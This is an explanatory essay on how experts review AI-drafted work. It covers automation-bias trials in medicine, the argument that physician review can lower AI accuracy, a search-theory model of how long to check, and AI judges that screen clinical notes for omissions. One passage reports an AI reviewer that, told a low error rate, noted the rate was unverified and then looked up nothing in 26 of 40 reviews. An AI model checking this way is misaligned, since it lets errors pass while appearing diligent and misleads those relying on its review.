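Researchers can observe an AI system's influence on experts most clearly by making some of its advice wrong on purpose. The best-known early example is a 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The error rate was far higher than in real products and no patient was at risk, so the experiment shows that wrong advice can sway experts but not how often it does so in a clinic.

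The effect may have little to do with whether the advice comes from AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. That group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with unaltered recommendations.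 After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants looked at the advice, which was optional. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

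#### Forty-six physicians and their citations

The August 2026 study *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues) used an AI system's natural mistakes instead of planted ones. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answers from CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. After judging whether each citation supported CORA's answer, they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Readers can use the study's counts to work out what happened in each of the 736 decisions.

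| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The physicians gave up a correct answer 23 times, or 4 percent of the answers they had got right alone. But for most of the answers they had got right alone, CORA was right too, so there was no bad advice to resist. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician gave up the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases, or 35 percent. That figure is more useful to anyone who relies on review to stop a wrong draft, and it shows why a rate like Rosbach and colleagues' 7 percent can sound more reassuring than it should.

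The bottom row shows how far the errors overlapped. Working alone, the physicians were wrong in 29 percent of decisions and CORA was wrong in 12.5 percent. If those errors had been independent, both would have been wrong about 27 times, but both were wrong 44 times. The physician did not end up with the right answer in any of those 44 cases.

Inattention is a poor explanation for these results, because the physicians had to assess every citation. They kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that no citation supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The citations did not necessarily cause them to change their answers, since some may have found the wrong answer plausible and therefore read the citations generously. Still, a lawyer who sees a real case cited for a point it does not support could be misled in the same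 way.

A warning from outside the drafting system might help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI received ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with serious errors planted in three. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on tests and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice, averaged from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. Three models from different families are less likely than the drafting model to repeat its mistake, although different models may still miss the same errors.

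### Judging the case before seeing the AI's answer

An obvious defence against anchoring is to make experts form their own view first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis of a case before giving their own, while the other answered first and could revise after seeing the AI's. In both groups, the system could also set the two analyses side by side and criticise each.

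Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent on average, and those who saw it second scored 82 percent. Answers that physicians gave without AI scored 75 percent. The 3-point gap between the two groups could easily be chance, and the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95 percent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

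The trial provides no evidence that judging first raises average scores, and some reason to think it lowers them on the most important decisions. This is not very surprising, because the AI alone averaged 87 percent, so a physician who moved towards its answer usually moved in the right direction. Among the physicians who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36 percent of cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 8 percent. Judging first should help mainly when the AI is wrong, and Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to test that.

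Other evidence suggests that a prior judgement offers only partial protection. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, yet they abandoned a third of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, and such a group might have done even worse.

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's analysis could depend on the physician's. In the group that answered first, physicians pasted their answers into the system, which had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 percent of the time. When the AI went first, its list included all three diagnoses from a physician working on the same case only 3 percent of the time. If a doctor tells a drafting tool what she suspects,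 its agreement is not an independent second opinion.

For an independent comparison, the expert and the system should each finish an answer without access to the other's. A doctor could read a patient's message about nausea, write "ask about pregnancy", and only then open a draft that the system wrote without her note. This would probably help most with catching omissions, because her note can remind her to look for something the draft left out. No trial has tested this method on drafted replies.

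### When the AI does better alone

All of this assumes the expert's judgement is worth protecting. In several recent studies, the AI system alone did better than the experts. Everett and colleagues began their work after a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. In that trial, physicians scored 76 percent on difficult cases with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

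Also in 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were better than the AI, and to fall short when the AI was better. Combinations also fell short on decisions, such as choosing between diagnoses, but did better on creation tasks, such as writing text. The gain on creation tasks was not statistically significant by itself, and only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks.

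An expert reviewing a draft can add to it or overrule its decisions. A doctor, for example, might add a missing question and leave the rest of the text alone, or replace the draft's diagnosis with their own. The pooled results are weak evidence that adding is more likely to help than overruling.

The gap between AI and physicians has since widened in some tests. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that starts from a patient's complaint, asks questions and orders tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 complex published cases, compared with 36.1 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference works. On 325 emergency department cases, the figures were 80.3 and 46.8 percent. The tests MAI-DxO chose would have cost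 between a third and a half as much as those the physicians chose.

The cases were simulations, and generalists would normally refer many of the complex ones to a specialist. But an earlier study in *Science* used the records of real emergency patients in Boston. In that study, an OpenAI reasoning model matched and often outperformed doctors, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). We can no longer safely assume that the reviewer knows better than the system that wrote the draft.

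#### The argument that review lowers quality

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, a physician who corrects its errors will probably make care worse. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) sets out their reasons. People often override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose skill. Emanuel and colleagues predict that AI could be ready to work autonomously in some, maybe many, medical workflows by 2030. Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

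The logic of the argument is sound, and a little algebra shows when it applies. Let p be the share of cases the AI gets right, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and s the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Review raises accuracy only if

c × (1 − p) > s × p, or c/s > p/(1 − p).

If the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the reviewer improves accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right one to a wrong one. If the AI is right 95 percent of the time, they must be more than 19 times as likely.

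The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did not meet this standard. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5 percent), while the physicians were right in 82.6 percent with its help. If we treat the physicians as reviewers of CORA's answers, they corrected 31 of its 92 errors (34 percent) and replaced 67 of its 644 correct answers with wrong ones (10 percent). They were about three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to replace a right one, but they needed to be seven times as likely. In most of the 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and kept it. CORA's lead may be smaller on new cases, since the questions came from public collections that could have been in its underlying model's training data.

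The same pattern appeared in the g-AMIE study, where physicians' edits worsened the system's diagnoses more often than they improved them. Both results are about choosing an answer, so they provide little evidence on whether a doctor should check a letter for the wrong dose, where a correction rarely makes the letter worse.

Experts can also give AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but its assistance did not improve their accuracy on average, because they discounted its output too heavily. Assistance helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they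 are unsure. Clinicians would not review the cases the AI reads, so the proposal depends on the AI's confidence being well founded.

### Replies to the argument

Some errors do far more harm than others, so accuracy alone doesn't determine whether review is worthwhile. In the CORA study, review corrected 31 errors and introduced 67. It would still have been worthwhile if each corrected error would have done more than about 2.2 times (67/31) as much harm as each introduced one. Whether corrected errors are that much more harmful depends on the setting, so it has to be checked in each one.

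Local knowledge is probably the best reason to keep a reviewer. A family doctor may know that the patient stopped taking a drug in March, or that she plays down her symptoms. The doctor can then independently catch errors that come from missing information, however strong the AI's reasoning is. Simulated cases don't test this advantage, because everything there is to know is in the file. The advantage shrinks if someone gives the system the same information, and a reviewer who has never met the patient and reads the same record as the AI doesn't have it at all. Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of the evidence comes from simulated encounters, and that in a few recent studies physicians matched or beat AI, including on cases with unusual features.

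The choice of treatment also depends on the patient's values. When two treatments offer different balances between a longer life and a more comfortable one, greater diagnostic accuracy cannot settle which the patient should choose. A clinician who talks to her can find out what matters to her and change the plan accordingly. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, asks whether people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in the emergency room. Many would not, which is a reason to involve a doctor but does not show that the doctor's review improves the diagnosis.

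Supporters of review also argue that a system that is right 95 percent of the time may be wildly wrong in the remaining cases, in ways a person would see at once. This is a good reason for review when the error is obvious, like a reply addressed to the wrong patient, but a weaker one when the failure is subtle or widespread. Sánchez describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which hundreds of American hospitals used before any independent evaluation. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians had been seeing its alerts one patient at a time, and nobody had recognised how poor it was.

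Accountability may justify having a human reviewer even where review lowers accuracy, but a hospital that has doctors review AI output for this reason should not also present their approval as a safety check.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

An expert's judgement could also become less valuable over time if reviewers stop doing the work themselves. Sánchez's review found direct evidence of this in only one study, the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors working without AI found fewer growths after their clinics had begun using it. The result is hard to dismiss. The 19 doctors were experienced, and the study compared 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the tool was introduced. The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for other measured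 factors.

Three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over years. The doctors may instead have got used to waiting for a prompt, a habit they could reverse quickly. The patients or the season may also have differed. In a separate randomised trial, using the same kind of tool raised the share of colonoscopies that found a growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. Patients therefore lose out mainly when the tool is unavailable or the doctor has to catch what it misses.

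Everything beyond this is prediction. Emanuel and colleagues expect physicians' skills in diagnosis and documentation to erode, and Bainbridge's account of process plants gives a reason to believe them. But nobody has measured whether doctors who review AI-drafted replies become worse at writing their own or at noticing what a draft leaves out. Reviewing drafts could also teach doctors something, just as tutors supervising LearnLM learned new ways of asking questions.

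Learning from the drafts also has a risk, however. A junior doctor who has read thousands of AI replies and written very few may start to judge replies by how closely they resemble the AI's. If the drafts usually fail to ask about pregnancy, the doctor might too, even when judging the case before opening the draft. Researchers could test for this by having doctors answer some messages without a draft every few months and checking whether their omissions become more like the tool's.

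## What checking costs and what makes it cheaper

Reviewing a draft takes time, sometimes more than the draft saves. If a doctor spends four minutes checking a reply that would have taken three minutes to write, the draft has added a minute of work, even if the doctor catches every error. A doctor who skips the check saves those four minutes, but any errors in the draft reach the patient.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each receive an AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. Writing the brief by hand would take 90 minutes. One analyst compares the draft with the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six. The second analyst is 28 minutes faster only because they didn't check the figures, and whether that is a saving depends on how much the two errors harm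 the people who rely on the brief.

### How long a reviewer should check

Lijo, an independent researcher, turns this trade-off into a model that treats checking as a search. The mathematics comes from Bernard Koopman, who worked on search theory for the US Navy in the 1940s. If someone looks steadily but has no idea where the target is, the chance that they still haven't found it falls exponentially with time. The model has four main quantities:

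- *q* is the share of drafts that contain an error.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there.
- *R* is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
- *c* is the cost of an escaped error, in minutes of anyone's time.

A reviewer who checks for V minutes has a probability of 1 − e^(−V/κ) of finding an error that is present. If κ is 5, the reviewer finds 63 percent of errors in five minutes, 86 percent in ten and 95 percent in fifteen. The reviewer finds fewer errors with each extra minute, and should stop when another minute of checking is expected to save less than a minute of trouble later.

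Finding an error saves c − R minutes, because someone repairs it now instead of dealing with the consequences. At the start, each minute of checking has roughly a q/κ chance of finding one. Checking is therefore worthwhile only if q(c − R)/κ is greater than 1, or in other words if q is above the threshold

q† = κ/(c − R).

Above that threshold, the best checking time is κ ln(q/q†), where ln is the natural logarithm.

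In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and c, the time it takes to sort out an escaped error, is 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85 percent. The formulas give these results for tools of different quality.

| Drafts with an error | Best checking time per draft | Errors caught | Errors that escape per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 8.5 |
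| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 3% | 6.3 minutes | 72% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 5 |

A better tool makes the work faster, but surprisingly, the same number of errors go undetected (last column) until the tool is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. This is because the reviewer keeps checking until the chance that the draft has an undetected error falls to 0.85 percent. With a better tool, that chance starts lower, so the reviewer stops sooner.

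Making errors easier to find has a different effect. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, the threshold falls to 0.42 percent and half as many errors escape. If the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time, the reviewer also finishes sooner, after 7.9 minutes instead of 12.3. If it is wrong 1 percent of the time, the reviewer should check for longer, 2.1 minutes instead of 0.8, because checking that was barely worthwhile is now well worth the time. The combined loss from checking time and escaped errors falls in both cases.

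### Trusting the tool too much

These results assume that the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose the tool is wrong in 10 percent of drafts but the reviewer believes it is wrong in only 1 percent. The reviewer then checks each draft for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and misses about 85 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but including the extra errors, the result is a net loss of 33.5 minutes per draft.

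The opposite mistake does much less harm. Someone who believes the tool is ten times worse than it is spends about 7 unnecessary minutes checking each draft. A reviewer who is unsure how good a tool is should therefore assume it is fairly bad.

Lijo applies the same accounting to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants were given a task that the researchers knew GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5 percent got the right answer. Consultants who had GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60 percent got it right. AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because a mistake in an experiment has few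 consequences. Either explanation fits the data.

### When it is safe to stop checking

According to the model, a reviewer can stop checking once the error rate is below the threshold, but someone first has to establish that it is. If an organisation audits k drafts and finds no errors, it can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/k). Lowering that upper bound to 0.85 percent requires auditing 352 drafts on the same kind of task without finding an error.

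Even a good tool would usually fail this test. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5 percent is good enough to go unchecked in this example, but it would pass 352 audits without an error only about 17 percent of the time. The calculation assumes the auditors find every error. If they found only a third, roughly as the physicians did in Biro and colleagues' simulation, the organisation would need about 1,060 clean audits.

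### Where the model breaks down

The model assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, and that repairing it leaves the draft sound. But a long clinical note can contain several errors, and editors sometimes make a draft worse.

It also assumes that reviewers decide in advance how long to check. If they instead stop at the first error they find, the escape rate rises slightly as the tool improves, from 0.60 percent when the tool is wrong 30 percent of the time to 0.84 percent when it is wrong 2 percent of the time. If the search curve is not exponential, checking time no longer follows the logarithm and the escape rate drifts. Lijo proves that the result about over-trust holds for any search curve. A reviewer who trusts the tool too much never takes longer and never lets fewer errors through than one who judges it correctly.

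Another assumption is that reviewers care about all the harm an escaped error does, although it usually falls on someone else. Suppose a doctor under pressure to empty an inbox counts an escaped error as 60 minutes lost instead of 600. The threshold for checking rises to 5/50, or 10 percent, and the doctor has no reason to check a tool that is wrong in one draft out of ten.

The exponential curve also implies that a reviewer will eventually find any error, which is unrealistic for many omissions. A doctor who does not think of diabetic ketoacidosis on the first reading may not think of it on the fifth. If a reviewer could never find one in five of a tool's errors, a tool that is wrong 10 percent of the time would let through at least 20 errors per 1,000 drafts, however long the reviewer spent. With a tool that is wrong 1 percent of the time, that minimum would fall to two. Lijo's claim that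 better tools do not reduce escaped errors therefore applies only to errors the reviewer can find.

Lijo tested some of the predictions using AI reviewers instead of people. A Claude model checked AI-drafted briefs containing nine figures, and could look up any line of the companies' filings. Its instructions told it to count a lookup as 3 minutes of time and an error that got through as ten hours. In one comparison, 30 percent of the drafts had a planted error. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When they said 3 percent, the model made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5 percent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Warning the model that the stated rate was unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the model wrote that the rate was unverified and then looked up nothing.

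The AI reviewer nearly always checked either everything or nothing, whereas the model predicts that effort adjusts gradually. It also worked from costs stated in its instructions, which human reviewers rarely have. Nobody has yet tested the most important prediction for drafting tools, that making errors easier to find reduces both uncaught errors and total time.

### Checking times in practice

The time needed to find an error, κ, seems shortest for people who already know the right answer. At the Norwegian newspaper Bergens Tidende, where reporters check AI summaries of their own stories, the development editor told Trattner that a check takes the reporter from a few seconds to a couple of minutes. An editor's review adds a minute or two. Writing the summary by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. These are estimates, and Trattner found no newsroom that had timed its checks.

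Trattner contrasts this with surveys of office workers, who often check work they did not do. In a Workday survey of 3,200 employees who use AI, rework took up nearly 40 percent of the time AI saved. In a BetterUp and Stanford survey of 1,150 American employees, each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. The comparison is loose because the office documents were longer and both surveys use self-reported data.

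Hospitals have better data, because their software logs when a doctor opens a message, starts a reply and sends it. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) analysed 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital in 2024. Clinicians saw the patient's message and a draft by GPT-4, then chose whether to start from the draft or a blank page. They started from the draft in 58 percent of cases, but usually deleted nearly all of it. Only about a quarter of all replies kept a meaningful part of the draft, which the researchers defined as a word match of at least 10 percent.

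| How the clinician replied | Median time before starting | Median time writing | Median total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping at least 10% | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping less than 10% | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |

Clinicians who kept part of the draft wrote faster but took 19 seconds longer to start, so the total time hardly changed. The drafts they kept had a median of 53 words, which takes about 13 seconds to read at four words a second. That leaves roughly six seconds for anything beyond one reading, such as comparing the draft with the patient's record. Clinicians may have done more checking while they edited, but the logs cannot show this. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues consider the varied use of drafts a sign of safe use, although they did not check the replies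 for errors.

Clinicians in New York used drafts less often. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals for ten months and found that they used 19.4 percent of drafts. The share rose from 12 to 20 percent as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 seconds without one.

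The professionals saw about four unused drafts for every one they used, so spending more than about six seconds on each unused draft would cancel the 24 seconds saved. The tool drafted replies to every message, including the 80 percent that nobody answered. Drafting only where a reply is likely would avoid much of this wasted time. The true saving may also be smaller than 24 seconds, since people probably used the drafts for messages that were easy to answer anyway.

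Other hospitals have had similar results. An early study of 122 physicians at UC San Diego Health, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, found that drafts were associated with longer reading times, longer replies and no change in the time spent replying. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports inconsistent time savings across live pilots, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Drafts may make starting a reply less tiring without saving time.

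These studies mostly used GPT-4, and newer models may write drafts that need less work. Research at Dartmouth gives some idea of how much drafts still need to improve. Seegmiller and colleagues collected 146,000 conversations in which clinicians had written their own replies to patients' messages. They generated AI drafts for a small sample and used software to estimate how much a clinician would change. The hospital did not allow their models to answer live messages, although Dartmouth's own news account describes the research as a study of a portal that uses AI to draft replies.

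By that estimate, the best drafts would reduce editing by 25 to 26 percent. Timothy Burdick, a physician on the research team, told Dartmouth that a doctor who has to edit 75 percent of a message may spend more time than it takes to write one from scratch. He guessed that a draft would bring a substantial benefit only if the doctor had to edit less than 30 percent of it. The best drafts in the study were therefore close to the point where Burdick thinks using a draft might take longer than writing without one. The team has not yet measured how long clinicians spend editing.

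Checking also limits how much time a perfect drafting tool could save. Lijo uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, in which an expert took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review an AI system's attempt. If an expert has to review every attempt, even a tool that instantly produced flawless work could make the process at most 3.7 times as fast.

### When there are more drafts than reviewers can check

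Reviewers can check every draft properly only if they have enough time for all of them. Naito (2026) writes this condition as V × L ≤ C in *Flow-by-Flow*, where V is here the number of items to review, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' total time. A doctor with an hour a day for drafts that need 12 minutes each could check five properly. If 60 arrived and the doctor gave each a minute, Lijo's formula implies the doctor would catch about 18 percent of the errors.

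Better tools may not solve this problem. In Lijo's example, cutting the error rate from 10 percent to 1 percent lets a reviewer check about fifteen times as many drafts in the same hours. But the share of drafts with an escaped error stays at 0.85 percent, so if the organisation fills those hours with new drafts, about fifteen times as many errors escape.

Tate and Yang describe companies where someone with an AI tool can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then needs hours to read and correct it. Reviewers said they sometimes have to "let it go". A senior manager at a multinational said the company aimed to cut its engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months. If the company produces as much as before, each remaining engineer will have four times as much to check.

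There is also some evidence that having less time makes reviewers more lenient. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

Naito argues that hiring reviewers only postpones overload when anyone can submit work, as with patents, court filings and scientific papers. If the load grows by 30 percent a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by 2.6 years. Cutting the load by 95 percent once, for example with a much faster way of checking, delays it by 11.4 years. Only slowing the growth makes a lasting difference, so Naito proposes limiting how much material enters review, based on countable features such as pages and references. The growth rates are assumptions, and such limits could delay people with urgent or legitimate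 claims. The argument applies less to a hospital, where the number of patients limits the number of messages, although a hospital can still add to the load by drafting replies that nobody needs.

### Aids that help a reviewer find errors

If an organisation cannot give reviewers more time, it can try to help them find more errors per minute. Whether an aid does this depends on whether it lowers κ or only makes reviewers feel that they need to check less.

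A link to the source lowers κ when it takes the reviewer straight to the evidence. In Lijo's experiment, every AI review that looked up a line exposing a wrong figure corrected it, so errors escaped only when the review had not looked at such a line. That is a favourable case, because two figures either match or they don't. A lawyer who follows a link to a court decision still has to work out whether it supports the argument, and the physicians who used CORA often misjudged whether a citation did. Links from a draft to its sources also don't help reviewers find omissions, since missing text cannot have a link. To catch those, software has to start from the source and mark the passages the draft leaves out, as in Bedi and colleagues' study of medical summaries.

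Highlighting uncertain text is meant to show reviewers where to look. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of showing uncertainty with 192 people answering eight difficult medical questions. Everyone saw the same AI answers, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on each word the model was unsure about.

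None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each reasoning step were supposed to direct people's checking, but they made people search and follow links less, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. The questions were too hard for most laypeople, and experts might make better use of the same information.

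One reason is that readers may assume unmarked text is safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating uncertainty phrase by phrase, warns that readers of a partly highlighted answer may infer that the rest has been checked. The warning matters most when a model is confidently wrong. Some methods estimate uncertainty by measuring disagreement among several generated answers, so an invented fact that appears in every answer gets a low uncertainty score. In Lijo's terms, highlighting lowers κ for the errors it marks but can lead the reviewer to underestimate the error rate in the unmarked text.

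The design of the display probably matters too. *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grouped uncertain passages into a ranked list of things to inspect, each with relevant context and options for what to do next. In a study with 18 participants, people verified text more efficiently and with less effort using this list than using confidence cues alone. The study was too small to show whether they also missed fewer serious errors.

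Explanations have a mixed record. Villavicencio and colleagues cite studies in which explanations failed to help or even increased over-reliance. An explanation gives the reviewer more text to read, and helps only if it makes the answer easier to verify. If a draft lists the factors of 6 and of 9, a tutor can easily see that the highest common factor is 3. But a draft explaining that acid-reflux drugs can upset the stomach doesn't help a doctor check whether the drug caused this patient's nausea. Lijo credits Fok and Weld (2024) with the broader argument that AI advice is more useful when people can verify it than when it is merely accurate.

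### Using a second model to screen drafts

Software can also review drafts before a person does. In October 2026, the second model in Schibsted's headline tool rejected about one in six of the first model's suggestions, according to Trattner. This keeps some bad suggestions away from journalists at little cost. But the figure does not show what share of the bad suggestions the second model caught, or how many acceptable ones it rejected.

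Screening lowers q but doesn't change κ. If the screen in Lijo's example removes half of the wrong drafts, the reviewer can spend about 3.5 minutes less on each remaining draft, but no fewer errors will escape. The result could be worse if the errors that get past the screen are also the hardest for a person to notice. A reviewer who knows a draft has passed a screen may also overestimate the screen.

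How well a screen works depends heavily on the kind of error. Fox and colleagues tested AI judges, models that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation and flag problems. They built 293 notes with a fact removed and 202 with something added or altered, and paired each with a clean version of the same note. They tried eight designs, which differed in whether the instructions mentioned missing information, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it ran once or eight times.

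The main measure was how often a judge scored the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half, so guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Results are even weaker when a judge has no clean version to compare against, as is the case in practice. The design best at ranking the pairs flagged 8.3 percent of the notes with an omission and 6.5 percent of the notes without one.

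Fox and colleagues tried changing the wording of the instructions, averaging several runs and using software to search for better instructions. These changes affected how many notes the judges flagged, but didn't make the judges usefully better at telling the two kinds apart. This is probably because the model can look up an added statement in the transcript but has nothing to look up when something is omitted.

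#### Listing the facts first

It helps to reverse the procedure, so that the software first lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether the note includes each one. Fox and colleagues tested two versions. In the first, a model lists the facts without seeing the note, another step removes weak entries and grades the rest by importance, and a final step marks each fact as present or absent. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent. In the second, a single model, given time to reason, lists and checks the facts in one go and scores the note out of 10. Any note that scores below 10 is flagged.

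| Method | Score on omissions | Score on added or altered content | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge asked an open question | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Fact list in separate steps | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Fact list within one prompt | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

About a third of the improvement in the scores came from having a list, and the rest came from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. Averaging those verdicts made omissions harder to catch, because each note had about 38 facts and one missing allergy barely changes the average. In one set of tests, averaging caught 7.6 percent of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6 percent at the same false-alarm rate.

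The single prompt finds more omissions and costs about 5 cents a note, but it gives only a score, so the reviewer has to reread the note to find what is wrong. The version with separate steps costs about 45 cents a note and identifies the missing fact, so the doctor can check within seconds whether, say, an allergy to clindamycin should be in the note. Agreement on that omission is close to what chance would produce (κ near zero).

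Neither version justifies trusting a note just because it isn't flagged. If a fifth of all notes had an omission, about 16 percent of the notes that the version with separate steps did not flag would still have one, compared with about 14 percent for the single prompt. A doctor who assumes an unflagged note is complete would be making the mistake that *SpanUQ* describes with unhighlighted text.

Both versions also fail when the note leaves a fact out of its proper place but mentions it elsewhere. Of 57 such notes, the first version caught none and the second caught four. On notes from commercial products, the first flagged 52 percent of those with a known omission and the second flagged 85 percent, but they also flagged 22 and 44 percent of those in which an earlier audit had found no omissions. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the audit missed. After the researchers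 adjusted the single prompt's threshold, it flagged 32 percent of the notes with a known omission, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

Stronger models might do better. Most of the judges in the study ran without step-by-step reasoning, and allowing it raised one design's score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. A model from another company showed the same gap between omissions and added content, but one of its designs flagged about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms. The version with separate steps is poor at finding added content, so a hospital that used it would also need an ordinary judge.

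Software can also remind a doctor of common omissions without writing or checking a draft. Seegmiller and colleagues suggest short prompts about what kind of content to consider, especially where clinicians differ about what to include. For the patient with nausea, a prompt to consider asking about symptoms or medication takes a second or two to read and contains no claims for the doctor to verify. The doctor might still not think of pregnancy, though, and doctors who see such prompts on every message may stop reading them.

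### Machine-checked proofs

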